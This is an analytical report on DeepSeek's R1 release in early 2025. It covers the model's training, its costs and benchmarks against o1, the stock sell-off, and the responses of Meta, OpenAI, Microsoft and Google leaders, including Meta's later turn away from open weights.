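# How Western AI lab leaders and staff reacted to DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025

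## What DeepSeek released and where its rivals stood in January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, released the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, the best model OpenAI then sold, at a small fraction of the price. Within a week, DeepSeek's chatbot was the top free app on Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, had lost more stock market value in one day than any company before it. Leaders and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and other Western developers spent the following weeks responding. Much of the argument was about a figure of $5.6 million, which people used to refer to several different things.

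### The company and its owner

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng that uses AI to predict market movements. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025) reports that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 as a side project and launched DeepSeek in 2023. The fund's websites and WeChat posts, which Baptista reviewed for Reuters, suggest that the buying began slightly earlier. High-Flyer put a cluster of 1,100 Nvidia A100 chips into operation in 2020, at a cost of 200 million yuan, and finished a second one of around 10,000 chips a year later for 1 billion yuan (roughly $165 million in total). Both clusters predate the US controls on selling advanced AI chips to China, which have covered the A100 since September 2022.

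Liang held 55% of High-Flyer and 99% of its voting rights. Baptista could not establish how much the fund put into DeepSeek. TechCentral's *Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund rout* (2025) reported that the fund's assets had fallen by more than a third from a peak above $12 billion. Still, Liang told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the embargo on high-end chips was.

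### V3 and R1: two stages of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. In the first and usually largest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text one token (a word fragment) at a time. Developers then train it further in a second stage. DeepSeek released the results of the two stages as separate products, about a month apart.

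DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, after pretraining it and then giving it a small amount of further training to make it usable as a chatbot. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, using 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have slower links between chips than Nvidia's H100s. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The work per token grows with the number of parameters in use, so V3 needs far less computing power to train and run than a dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token.

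DeepSeek made R1 by putting V3's pretrained base through a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by reward. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how it was trained to do this. The model writes 16 attempts at a mathematics or programming problem. A simple program checks each final answer, or runs the code against tests, and assigns a reward. The algorithm then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats with new problems.

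In this first phase, the team gave the model no worked examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run, and its chains of thought grew much longer. The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. So the team went back to V3's base, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They then retrained the base on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct answers from the improved model, and produced R1 with a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

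DeepSeek published R1 with open weights: anyone could download the model's numbers and run them on their own machines. Many speakers in 2025 called this "open source", although DeepSeek kept its training data to itself. The licence was permissive. In its release notice DeepSeek (2025) allowed commercial use and invited others to practise distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. DeepSeek had already distilled R1 into six smaller models built on Meta's Llama and on Qwen, another family of open models. (OpenAI would soon voice the suspicion that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs in the same way.)

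### What the $5.6 million covers

The $5.6 million figure for V3 is an estimate rather than a sum anyone paid. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million H800 GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. Of that, $5.328 million was for pretraining, $238,000 for extending the model to handle longer documents, and $10,000 for post-training.

The same engineers wrote that the total excludes earlier research and the trial runs in which they tested designs and data, so it leaves out failed experiments. It also excludes salaries, the purchase price of the chips, and the training that turned V3 into R1. In January 2025 DeepSeek had given no figure for that training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, used the details DeepSeek had published to estimate its cost at about $1 million. This was too high, as Guo and colleagues put the cost at $294,000 in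 a later revision of their paper, again at $2 an hour. Epoch had needed to guess how much text the model wrote during training, and assumed 1,024 problems per step with 64 attempts each. The paper gives 32 problems with 16 attempts each.

The two training stages together cost under $6 million, so leaving out the reinforcement learning made little difference to the widely quoted figure. The larger omissions were hardware, staff and experiments. High-Flyer's two early clusters alone cost about thirty times that figure. V3 was trained on different chips, but Guo and colleagues used A100s for preparatory experiments on a smaller model before moving to R1, and neither stage's total includes that computing time.

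The figure is credible for what it measures. Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding its true costs, and Epoch AI checked the reported hours against the computation required. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 37 billion active parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens needs roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's cluster could do that in 55 days at only 23% of its theoretical speed. Epoch found no evidence of underreporting and concluded that the reported hours were, if anything, high for such a model.

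The $5.6 million figure covered only the computing for one successful training run, but news reports applied it more broadly. Fortune (2025) gave it as what DeepSeek had spent "developing its model". The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'* attached it to DeepSeek's "latest models" in a story about R1, and compared it with the billions that American firms were spending on AI, which also paid for research, staff and data centres. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to that comparison in an essay before the end of January.

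### R1 beside o1

The natural comparison for R1 was OpenAI's o1, which had started the trend towards reasoning models in September 2024. The scores below come from Guo and colleagues. The prices are what developers paid at R1's launch to use each model through its maker's servers (the API price). They come from DeepSeek's notice and *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

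| | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Price per million tokens read | $0.55 | $15.00 |
| Price per million tokens read, if stored from an earlier request | $0.14 | $7.50 |
| Price per million tokens written | $2.19 | $60.00 |

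DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of running the model itself, because access from mainland China was difficult. The three scores here match those OpenAI (2024) had published for the December version of o1. Of the 11 tests for which both models had scores, o1 led on six. Epoch AI suspected that o1 was slightly better than this implies, because labs have some freedom to choose which results they publish, but judged the two models comparable for most uses. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site independent of DeepSeek, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and an experimental Google model, after the site adjusted for length and formatting.

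R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and Guo and colleagues acknowledged that it was not a huge improvement over V3 in software engineering.

The price gap was much harder to dispute than the scores. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much as DeepSeek per token, for both input and output. List prices include profit margins as well as costs, so the gap doesn't show how much more efficient DeepSeek's model was. Epoch AI thought that most of the difference came from OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's willingness to sell at close to cost, though it could not rule out that R1 was also somewhat cheaper to run.

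### What the rivals offered

OpenAI restricted access to o1. ChatGPT's free tier did not include it, and developers could not use the full model until 17 December 2024, when OpenAI opened it only to its highest usage tier. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes the full version of its o1 reasoning model available* (2024) described that tier as customers with an account at least a month old who spent $1,000 or more a month. A more capable successor, o3, existed but was not yet widely available.

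Even paying users could not read o1's reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) said that the company would hide the raw chain of thought and show a summary written by the model. For safety, OpenAI wanted to monitor what the model was thinking, which meant leaving those thoughts untrained and unpolished, and it did not want users to see them in that state. It also cited "competitive advantage". In Epoch AI's reading of R1, a modest amount of training on another model's reasoning was enough to turn an ordinary base model into a competent reasoner, which suggests why keeping o1's reasoning from competitors mattered. DeepSeek showed R1's chain of thought in full, and anyone could try the model for free on its website.

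Anthropic had no reasoning model on sale. Its best-known model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered without a separate reasoning step, and it scored 16.0% on the AIME, a mathematics exam, in DeepSeek's tests. But it scored 50.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, ahead of both R1 and o1. Programmers therefore had less reason to switch to R1 than the mathematics results might suggest.

Of DeepSeek's rivals, Meta had the most similar strategy, since it also published its models' weights. Its Llama 3 models were dense, and the largest had 405 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Deepseek puts pressure on Meta with open source AI models* reported that this model had taken about eleven times as many GPU hours to train as V3. Much of that gap would be expected from the dense design if both models were trained on similar quantities of text, because the Llama model uses about eleven times as many parameters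 on each token. Epoch AI estimated that even the smaller Llama 3 70B used around twice V3's compute, yet it performed significantly worse, which Epoch attributed to architectural improvements that Llama lacked. Meta had not released a reasoning model either.

Google had announced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 and was still offering it mostly in experimental versions, including a reasoning model called Flash Thinking. Gemini-Exp-1206, the Google model that tied with R1 on Chatbot Arena, was also experimental. Google was therefore much closer to R1 in January than one would guess from the public attention it received.

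### From release to sell-off

When the stock market reacted, V3 and its reported $5.6 million training cost had been public for about a month, and R1 for a week. DeepSeek's phone app was also recent. It was released on 10 January and ran on V3, according to Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025).

- 20 January: DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights, a paper and API access.
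- 24 January: R1 stands level with o1 and Gemini-Exp-1206 at the top of Chatbot Arena.
- 26–27 January: DeepSeek's app passes ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's US App Store. The Hill placed this over the weekend and Dawn on Monday the 27th. Bloomberg's *China's DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff* (2025) carried the news at 08:21 UTC on the Monday, the middle of the night in New York, which may be why accounts differ.
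- 27 January: Nvidia's shares fall 17%. The Express Tribune's *Tech wipeout erases $1 trillion* (2025) put the loss at $589 billion, the largest that any company had suffered in one day, and more than double the previous record by the LSEG data in Free Malaysia Today's *Nasdaq, S&P 500 drop as China's DeepSeek AI model hits tech shares* (2025). The Nasdaq index loses over 3%. Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet were down when Fortune reported that day, while Meta's shares were up.

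## Meta: the reported war rooms, Llama 4 and the retreat from open weights

DeepSeek's success threatened Meta more directly than it threatened OpenAI or Anthropic, which sold access to closed models. Meta gave Llama away in the hope that other companies would build on it, and now DeepSeek was giving away something better. Meta's leaders said publicly that R1 had strengthened their belief in open models, while unnamed employees described panic to reporters. Fifteen months later Meta released Muse Spark, a model whose weights it did not share. Press accounts have presented these events as a series of causes and effects that began with R1. Some of this account is supported, but most of the connections rely on anonymous sources, and Meta had other reasons to change course.

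### Unease over V3 and the post on Blind

Meta's researchers were paying attention to DeepSeek before R1 came out. On 30 December 2024, four days after DeepSeek released V3, Stephanie Palazzolo wrote in The Information that senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta had reacted to it almost immediately. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called DeepSeek a "very advanced model" on Joe Rogan's podcast in early January, according to a Bloomberg article that TechCentral republished. He also said that China was "running at it super hard", and that if everyone was going to use one open model, it should be an American one.

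A much gloomier post appeared on Blind, a forum where employees discuss their companies anonymously. *Meta genai org in panic mode*, written as an insider's account of Meta's generative AI group, said that the trouble had started with V3, which left the unreleased Llama 4 "already behind in benchmarks". It described engineers "moving frantically" to take DeepSeek's work apart and copy whatever they could. Managers were reportedly worried about justifying the group's cost, since it had dozens of leaders who each earned more than DeepSeek had spent on training V3. The post said R1 had "made things even scarier". It argued that the group should have stayed small and led by engineers, but that too many people had joined it for the prestige.

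The post mentions R1, which suggests that its author wrote it on 20 January or later, and usonian (2025), a member of the discussion site Democratic Underground, linked to it on 23 January. The author was therefore recalling how people had felt about V3 some weeks earlier, and had also just seen R1.

Such a post can prove very little. Blind asks users to sign up with a work email address, so the author probably worked at Meta, but that doesn't show what job they had. Outsiders could not compare V3 with Llama 4, which Meta had not yet released. The author was also plainly angry about how managers had run the group, and so had a motive to exaggerate. Even if salaries at Meta were as high as the author claimed, comparing them with V3's $5.6 million is unfair because that figure left out what DeepSeek paid its own staff.

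### Four war rooms, or one team

Professional reporting followed within days. On Sunday 26 January, the day before Nvidia's shares collapsed, Kalley Huang and Palazzolo reported in The Information that AI researchers at Meta had been in "panic mode", and that leaders of some of its AI teams had openly worried about falling behind. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*, passed on the details for Fortune. Meta had reportedly assembled four groups of engineers, or war rooms, with these tasks:

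- Two groups would work out how High-Flyer had lowered the cost of training and running DeepSeek's models, so that Meta could use the same methods for Llama.
- One would try to find out what data DeepSeek had trained on.
- One would consider how to restructure Llama in the light of DeepSeek's designs.

Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model could outperform even the next version of Llama. Meta hoped to take the lead with that version, Llama 4. The report attributed the claim to people who said they knew what Oldham had told others.

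The Information cited two employees with direct knowledge of the effort to catch up, and one for the work of the two cost groups. Two insiders are a reasonable basis for a news story, but they may not be independent of the Blind post, which had used the words "panic mode" a few days earlier. The Decoder's *Chinese AI startup Deepseek rattles US tech sector with superior efficiency* treated the post as the first disclosure of the same scramble. Readers can't tell whether the person who wrote the post was also one of The Information's sources, in which case there would be fewer witnesses than there seem to be.

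Meta disputed the impression of an emergency but did not deny the report of four war rooms. A spokesperson, whom The Decoder identified as Jon Carvill, told The Information that Meta regularly evaluated all competing models and had done so since it formed its generative AI group. He added that the company was excited about the coming release of Llama 4.

Bloomberg's reporting was closer to Meta's version. In the article that TechCentral carried on 29 January, people familiar with the matter described a single internal team studying how DeepSeek had built its model and what it could do. They said Meta had done the same with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, and that the work might lower Meta's own research and development costs. Their description made the exercise sound routine, but it doesn't strictly conflict with the reported war rooms, since one team could have split into four groups.

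Zuckerberg gave the firmest confirmation when he told investors the same day that Meta was still digesting what DeepSeek had done and hoped to adopt some of it. The only sources for the number of groups, their separate tasks and Oldham's warning are still the unnamed employees cited by The Information.

The Information reported that Meta, after two years spent developing Llama, was evaluating whether to use DeepSeek's models in its advertising products. Investors did not seem to share the reported alarm. Meta's shares rose 1.9% on 27 January, although several Wall Street analysts suggested that day that the company had fallen behind. One possible reason for the rise is that Meta earned its money from advertising rather than selling models, so cheaper AI would cut its costs without hurting its sales. Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told Bloomberg that Meta was "a pretty good copycat"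 and would make up the lost ground within the year.

### What Meta's leaders said in public

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a long-standing advocate of open research, responded to R1 on 24 January, before the sell-off. According to Capacity's *Meta’s AI chief*, he wrote that people who took R1 as proof that China was overtaking the US were reading it wrong, and that the correct reading was "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones". He said DeepSeek had benefited from open work such as Llama and PyTorch, Meta's software for building neural networks, and had then added its own ideas and published them, so everyone else could benefit too.

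LeCun overstated his case when he said open source models were surpassing proprietary ones, since R1 had only roughly matched o1 and OpenAI was preparing to release the more capable o3. His point about the exchange of ideas was better supported, because Meta was then studying methods that DeepSeek had published.

Luke Sernau, a Google DeepMind researcher who had previously worked at Meta, told Bloomberg that Meta had released its models partly for "a chance to own the ecosystem", and that DeepSeek called this into question. R1 therefore threatened what Meta hoped to gain from openness, even if LeCun was right about the merits of openness as a way to do research.

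After the sell-off LeCun also defended the industry's spending. He wrote that investors had misunderstood where the money went, because much of it paid for inference (running models for users) and not for training. Serving AI assistants to billions of people takes a great deal of computing power, and features such as reasoning and video understanding would require still more. Data centres would therefore be needed even if training were cheap. This argument is weaker in DeepSeek's case, because its models were cheap to run as well as to train. LeCun left open whether users would pay enough to justify the expense.

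Zuckerberg addressed both subjects on 29 January. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), he argued for open models by comparing them to Open Compute, the project through which Meta shares its designs for data centre hardware. Meta had not been the first to build such systems, so it gained little by keeping its designs secret. Once it shared them, others adopted and improved them, suppliers standardised on them, and prices fell for everyone. He expected the same with Llama, because as more people used it, chipmakers and software platforms would increasingly tune their products to it, making it cheaper for Meta to run.

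That argument holds only if others adopt Llama. If the industry standardised on DeepSeek instead, suppliers would tune their products to DeepSeek's designs, and Meta would benefit only to the extent that its own models resembled them. Zuckerberg acknowledged this contest but described it in national terms, saying that there would be one open standard globally and that it was important for it to be American. He said the recent news had "only strengthened our conviction" that Meta was right to pursue this.

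An analyst from JPMorgan then asked what it would mean for Meta if DeepSeek and others used Llama to train models faster and more cheaply. Zuckerberg did not object, and said DeepSeek had done "a number of novel things", including advances that Meta would "hope to implement in our systems". He expected every new competitor to teach the field something.

He was more cautious about the effect on spending, saying it was too early to have a strong opinion. Even before R1, he said, Meta and other labs had expected pretraining to take a smaller share of their computing power, because reasoning models use more of it when answering. He said this did not mean they would need less computing power overall, and Meta had billions of users to serve. He would bet that heavy investment in infrastructure would be a major advantage, though he said it was possible that "we'll learn otherwise at some point".

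Meta kept its plan to spend $60–65 billion on capital projects in 2025, up from $39 billion the previous year (Oreskovic, *Mark Zuckerberg*, 2025). Zuckerberg had announced the plan on 24 January, after R1's release but before the market fell, and he stood by it on a call five days later. The total is also a poor measure of Meta's commitment to Llama, since most of the money would go to the core business, according to Susan Li, the chief financial officer, on the same call.

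### Did R1 change Llama 4?

On that call, Zuckerberg said Meta's goal for Llama 3 had been to make open models competitive with closed ones, and its goal for Llama 4 was to lead. Meta released two smaller versions of Llama 4 in April 2025 and promised a much larger one, Behemoth, for later. Unlike all earlier Llama models, which were dense, the new ones were mixtures of experts, like V3 and R1.

CNBC attributed this change largely to DeepSeek in a July 2025 article, which Siegler quotes at length in *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*. People familiar with the matter told CNBC that R1's popularity had caught Meta off guard in January and led it to reconsider Llama's architecture. Executives now thought they saw a way to build cheaper, more efficient models and perhaps overtake OpenAI. Some staff in the generative AI group wanted to keep Llama 4 dense. Meta had originally planned a dense model as the basis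 for better voice recognition, and outside developers generally find dense models easier to adapt. CNBC's sources said Meta chose the mixture of experts "due in part" to DeepSeek's innovations.

The dates make this account harder to accept. Zuckerberg told investors on 29 January, nine days after R1's release, that "Llama 4 mini is done with pre-training", and a developer has to settle a model's architecture before pretraining begins. If Llama 4 mini became one of the models released in April, Meta had almost certainly chosen the model's design before it saw R1.

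Meta could also have put that model aside and trained a new one. It had enough time, since DeepSeek had pretrained V3 in less than two months, and it had far more chips. The Decoder reported that Meta planned to bring more than 1.3 million GPUs online during 2025. Zuckerberg's remark doesn't settle whether Meta trained a new model, but if it did, CNBC's sources could be right and he was describing a model that the public never saw.

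R1 has the same architecture as V3, which DeepSeek had described in December, so whatever Meta's engineers learned from DeepSeek about mixtures of experts was available a month before R1. R1 added training in reasoning and enormous publicity. CNBC's sources may have remembered January as the turning point because that publicity brought DeepSeek to the executives' attention.

Meta also had good reasons of its own to want a cheaper design. Large dense models are expensive to run, and Zuckerberg expected Meta's AI assistant to reach more than a billion people that year. Most plausibly, DeepSeek helped to settle an argument inside Meta in favour of a design that already made sense for the company. The evidence supports saying that the choice was "due in part" to DeepSeek, but little more.

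### Why Llama 4 disappointed

Developers received Llama 4 badly. CNBC's sources said in July that some developers had just hoped for an improved Llama 3 and disliked the new architecture. They also said the models were not a significant leap over open models from China.

The architecture cannot be the whole explanation, because R1 was also a mixture-of-experts model and developers had adopted it eagerly. In January 2026, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, offered a different one. He told the journalist Alex Heath that Llama 4 "didn't have a point of view" and "wasn't amazing at anything", according to a post by Heath carried in Finviz's *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth calls Llama 4 a disappointment* (2026). That sounds like a product without a clear purpose, a problem Meta could have had even without DeepSeek.

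Still, DeepSeek did affect how people judged Llama 4. A year earlier, a decent new Llama might have been the best open model available. In April 2025 it had to beat R1 and other Chinese models, which anyone could download and compare. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that Meta was really roused by seeing DeepSeek overtake it in open-weight models. This was an outside judgement, but everyone could see that Meta had lost its lead. That loss is better evidence of DeepSeek's influence on Meta than anything reported about the war rooms.

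### From Llama to Muse Spark

Zuckerberg moved quickly after Llama 4 failed. In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion to buy a large stake in the data company Scale AI and hire its founder, Alexandr Wang, along with several of his engineers and researchers. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer. CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (December 2025) reported that Chris Cox, the chief product officer, no longer oversaw the generative AI group after the botched release. People with knowledge of the matter called Llama 4's failure a significant catalyst for Zuckerberg's change of direction.

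Meta's support for open weights weakened over the same months. In July 2024 Zuckerberg had written that open source was "quickly closing the gap" with closed models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be rigorous about mitigating risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". CNBC reported in July 2025 that executives and some of the new hires had discussed dropping Behemoth in favour of a more powerful proprietary model. A spokesperson replied that Meta's position on open source AI was "unchanged".

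CNBC also reported in its December article, citing unnamed sources, that some people at Meta were upset that R1 had incorporated pieces of Llama's architecture. To them, this showed the risks of open source and the need to overhaul the company's strategy.

It is unclear what they meant. The full R1 uses V3's mixture-of-experts design, whereas every Llama model at the time was dense. But DeepSeek did build some of R1's smaller, distilled versions on Llama, and LeCun had named Llama among the open work from which DeepSeek profited. Siegler goes further and asserts, without offering evidence, that DeepSeek had largely distilled R1 from Llama. In the documented cases, DeepSeek did the reverse, training Llama models on R1's outputs.

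Meta's leadership also could not have been surprised that a Chinese company used Llama. Meta formally blocked access from China, but it could not stop developers there from getting the weights elsewhere. In a 2024 interview that Bloomberg recalled in January 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta probably couldn't prevent Chinese rivals from stealing its models even if it kept them proprietary, and that "locking everything down would hamstring us". People inside Meta may well have resented R1, but Zuckerberg had foreseen and accepted that Chinese companies would use Meta's models.

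By the end of 2025 Meta was working on a model code-named Avocado, which CNBC's sources said could be proprietary. A day after CNBC's report, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Meta might launch it as a closed model and sell access to it. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a proprietary model, so its spokesperson's statement from the previous July no longer matched what the company did. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called Muse Spark Meta's most credible AI model yet, and by August Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) placed Meta back among the leading developers. This recovery doesn't prove that closing the weights helped, because Meta had changed its staff, leadership and methods at the same time.

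### Reasons that had little to do with DeepSeek

The only direct evidence that R1 turned Meta against open weights is CNBC's report about how "some at Meta" felt. Other motives, including money, are better supported. Llama was expensive to develop and Meta gave it away, whereas it can charge for a closed model. Siegler writes that Zuckerberg had asked others to share the cost of Llama and none agreed. The evidence for this motive also comes mainly from anonymous sources and commentators, but it is a simpler explanation than a grudge over architecture, since OpenAI and Google already made money by selling access to their models.

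Personnel changes also mattered. CNBC reported that leaders of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs had questioned the open strategy, and that the newcomers brought working methods already standard at Silicon Valley's leading labs. Meanwhile LeCun, the strongest public defender of open models, decided to leave and found a startup. People familiar with the matter told CNBC that a key factor in his decision was Meta's October 2025 cut of 600 jobs in its AI organisation, some of them in its long-standing research unit. LeCun declined to comment.

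Zuckerberg's own argument for openness was also a reason for a company that is behind to share its work. He told investors that sharing had worked for data centre hardware because Meta was not the first to build it and would have gained little from secrecy. But Meta meant to be ahead with Llama 4, and when that failed it spent billions of dollars on another attempt. The hardware analogy applied less as Meta came closer to having something its rivals lacked.

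OpenAI faced the same competitor as Meta but moved in the opposite direction, releasing open-weight models in August 2025. R1 put pressure on both companies to reconsider what they gave away, but it did not determine what they decided. Meta was probably influenced more by the failure of Llama 4 and its wish to sell access to its models.

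## What lab leaders and researchers said in public in late January and February

LeCun and Zuckerberg could present R1 as support for Meta's open models. R1 was more awkward for companies that sold closed models, because it was free and came close to their best. Their leaders mostly praised DeepSeek anyway. They disagreed about how much of its work was new and what it had really cost, but nearly all who discussed computing power expected the industry to need more of it.

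### Davos, before the sell-off

The first comments came at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in the week DeepSeek released R1 and before most investors had noticed it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the model "super impressive" on 22 January and said people should take developments in China "very, very seriously", according to Fortune (2025).

Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent Alphabet, sounded calmer. "We're probably a year-plus ahead in models," she said in an interview for Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025), though she would not call the outcome a foregone conclusion. Her estimate was too high for the models anyone could test. OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model only four months earlier, and that same week R1 tied with Google's experimental model on Chatbot Arena.

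Alexandr Wang disagreed with Porat the next day. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which sold training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta. He told CNBC that V3 was an "earth-shattering model" and that DeepSeek was "roughly on par with the best American models" (interview reproduced in Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S*, 2025).

He also said he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which it could not talk about because of US export controls. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, replied "Obviously" to a clip of this on 27 January, Fortune (2025) reported. Neither man offered evidence. Even if they were right, V3's reported cost could still be accurate, because a company can own far more chips than it uses for one training run. Epoch AI had found that the 2,048 chips DeepSeek named were enough to train V3.

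Miles Brundage gave the most detailed early assessment in an interview with Schneider (2025), published on 25 January as *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*. He had recently left OpenAI after six years, during which he led teams on policy research and on preparing for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks). He said R1's method had not surprised him. He had spent months arguing with people who were sure that o1 relied on an elaborate search technique, when he said it was basically reinforcement learning. OpenAI had published no paper on how it built o1, so DeepSeek's paper was the first clear public demonstration that such a simple method worked.

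Brundage compared the moment to the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, when researchers had a simple new idea that nobody had yet scaled up. He told ChinaTalk, Schneider's publication, that people were mistaking an early step for the final one. He rejected the claim that R1 showed chips no longer mattered, arguing that if having fewer chips were an advantage, the US could help its own companies by taking theirs away. He said DeepSeek had economised because it had to, and would have used more chips if it could.

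### Nadella and Altman on 27 January

On the day Nvidia's shares collapsed, Nadella posted a much more cheerful message than his warning at Davos. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, predicting that use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible. This was the first prominent use of the argument in the episode, and other executives soon repeated it. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman, Nvidia and Trump weigh in on Deepseek's market impact* (2025) called Nadella's post a "seemingly unsuccessful attempt" to calm investors.

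Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, waited until that night to respond. (Some copies of his posts, such as the one in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*, are dated 28 January because of the time difference.) He began by calling R1 "an impressive model, particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", praising it mainly for its most obvious strength. DeepSeek was advertising R1 as 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than o1, depending on the task, according to Business Recorder's *OpenAI chief Altman says DeepSeek’s R1 model ‘impressive’* (2025). Altman did not say whether he thought R1 was as good as o1, or how DeepSeek could charge so little.

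He added that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models", and he had some grounds for saying so, because OpenAI had already announced o3. In the same sentence he wrote that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". Critics soon contrasted his remarks with an answer he gave in India in June 2023, when he said a startup with $10 million would be "totally hopeless" competing with OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless'* (2025) collected some of the ridicule. The comparison is a little unfair to Altman, since DeepSeek's parent had spent about $165 million on its two early chip clusters alone. But he was wrong to suppose that any serious challenger would need OpenAI's budget.

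He added that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning it would bring some launches forward. This was the only promise in the thread that outsiders could soon check. He named no products or dates, leaving those for later announcements and a Reddit question session at the end of the week.

The rest of the thread was about OpenAI's plans. Altman was "mostly" excited to continue its research roadmap, and believed that "more compute is more important now than ever before". He expected the world to want "a LOT of ai" and to be amazed by the next generation of models, and looked forward to bringing everyone "AGI and beyond". He was answering investors, who had concluded that day that better AI might no longer require ever more chips. Altman gave no argument for his view, but his researchers tried to provide one.

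### OpenAI's researchers make the technical case

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, conceded more than Altman had when he congratulated DeepSeek that week on "an o1-level reasoning model". He wrote that its paper showed DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had used on the way to o1. OpenAI would soon say it suspected DeepSeek of training on OpenAI's outputs. That is compatible with Chen's statement, because a company can discover a training method independently and still take some of its data from a rival.

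Chen thought the outside reaction was "somewhat overblown", especially about cost. When pretraining was the only way to improve a model, he argued, developers had to pay for every gain through pretraining. Once they could also improve models by training them to reason, they could look for the cheapest combination of the two, so a given level of ability should cost less. By this reasoning, R1's low cost was to be expected. But a developer that wanted the best possible model could also spend more on both stages, and OpenAI intended to "push compute aggressively into both".

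Chen also argued that lowering costs and improving capabilities were becoming separate achievements. Through distillation, a developer can make a small model perform well without knowing how to build the stronger model it learns from. A provider can also cut its costs by making users wait longer for replies. He wrote that serving a model cheaply therefore "doesn't imply the ability to produce better capabilities". He ended by promising further price cuts and better models that quarter and through the year.

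This second argument holds better for R1's small distilled versions than for R1 itself. Chen himself said R1 was at o1's level, so DeepSeek had shown that it could produce the capability as well as serve it. Cost and capability are also less separate for reasoning models than Chen suggested. These models often do better when they write more before answering, so cheaper tokens allow a longer chain of thought, and sometimes a better answer, for the same money.

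Two of Chen's colleagues made the case for compute more simply. Noam Brown, who worked on reasoning models, described a curve of performance against compute. A better algorithm "bends" the curve, so the same compute yields more performance, while more compute moves a developer further along it, and a lab can do both. Stephen McAleer wrote that R1 had achieved great performance with a small amount of compute, and invited readers to "imagine what you can do with a large amount".

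Brown and McAleer had a good answer to the claim that R1 had refuted scaling, the practice of improving models by using more compute and data. DeepSeek had itself trained a very large model on 14.8 trillion tokens. But their answer didn't settle whether the extra performance from scaling would be worth the cost, which Nvidia's shareholders wanted to know.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, was less generous than Chen. He told reporters that DeepSeek had launched a good model that was "on par with where we were a number of months ago", according to The Hill. That timing roughly fits o1, which OpenAI had previewed in September 2024 and fully released in December.

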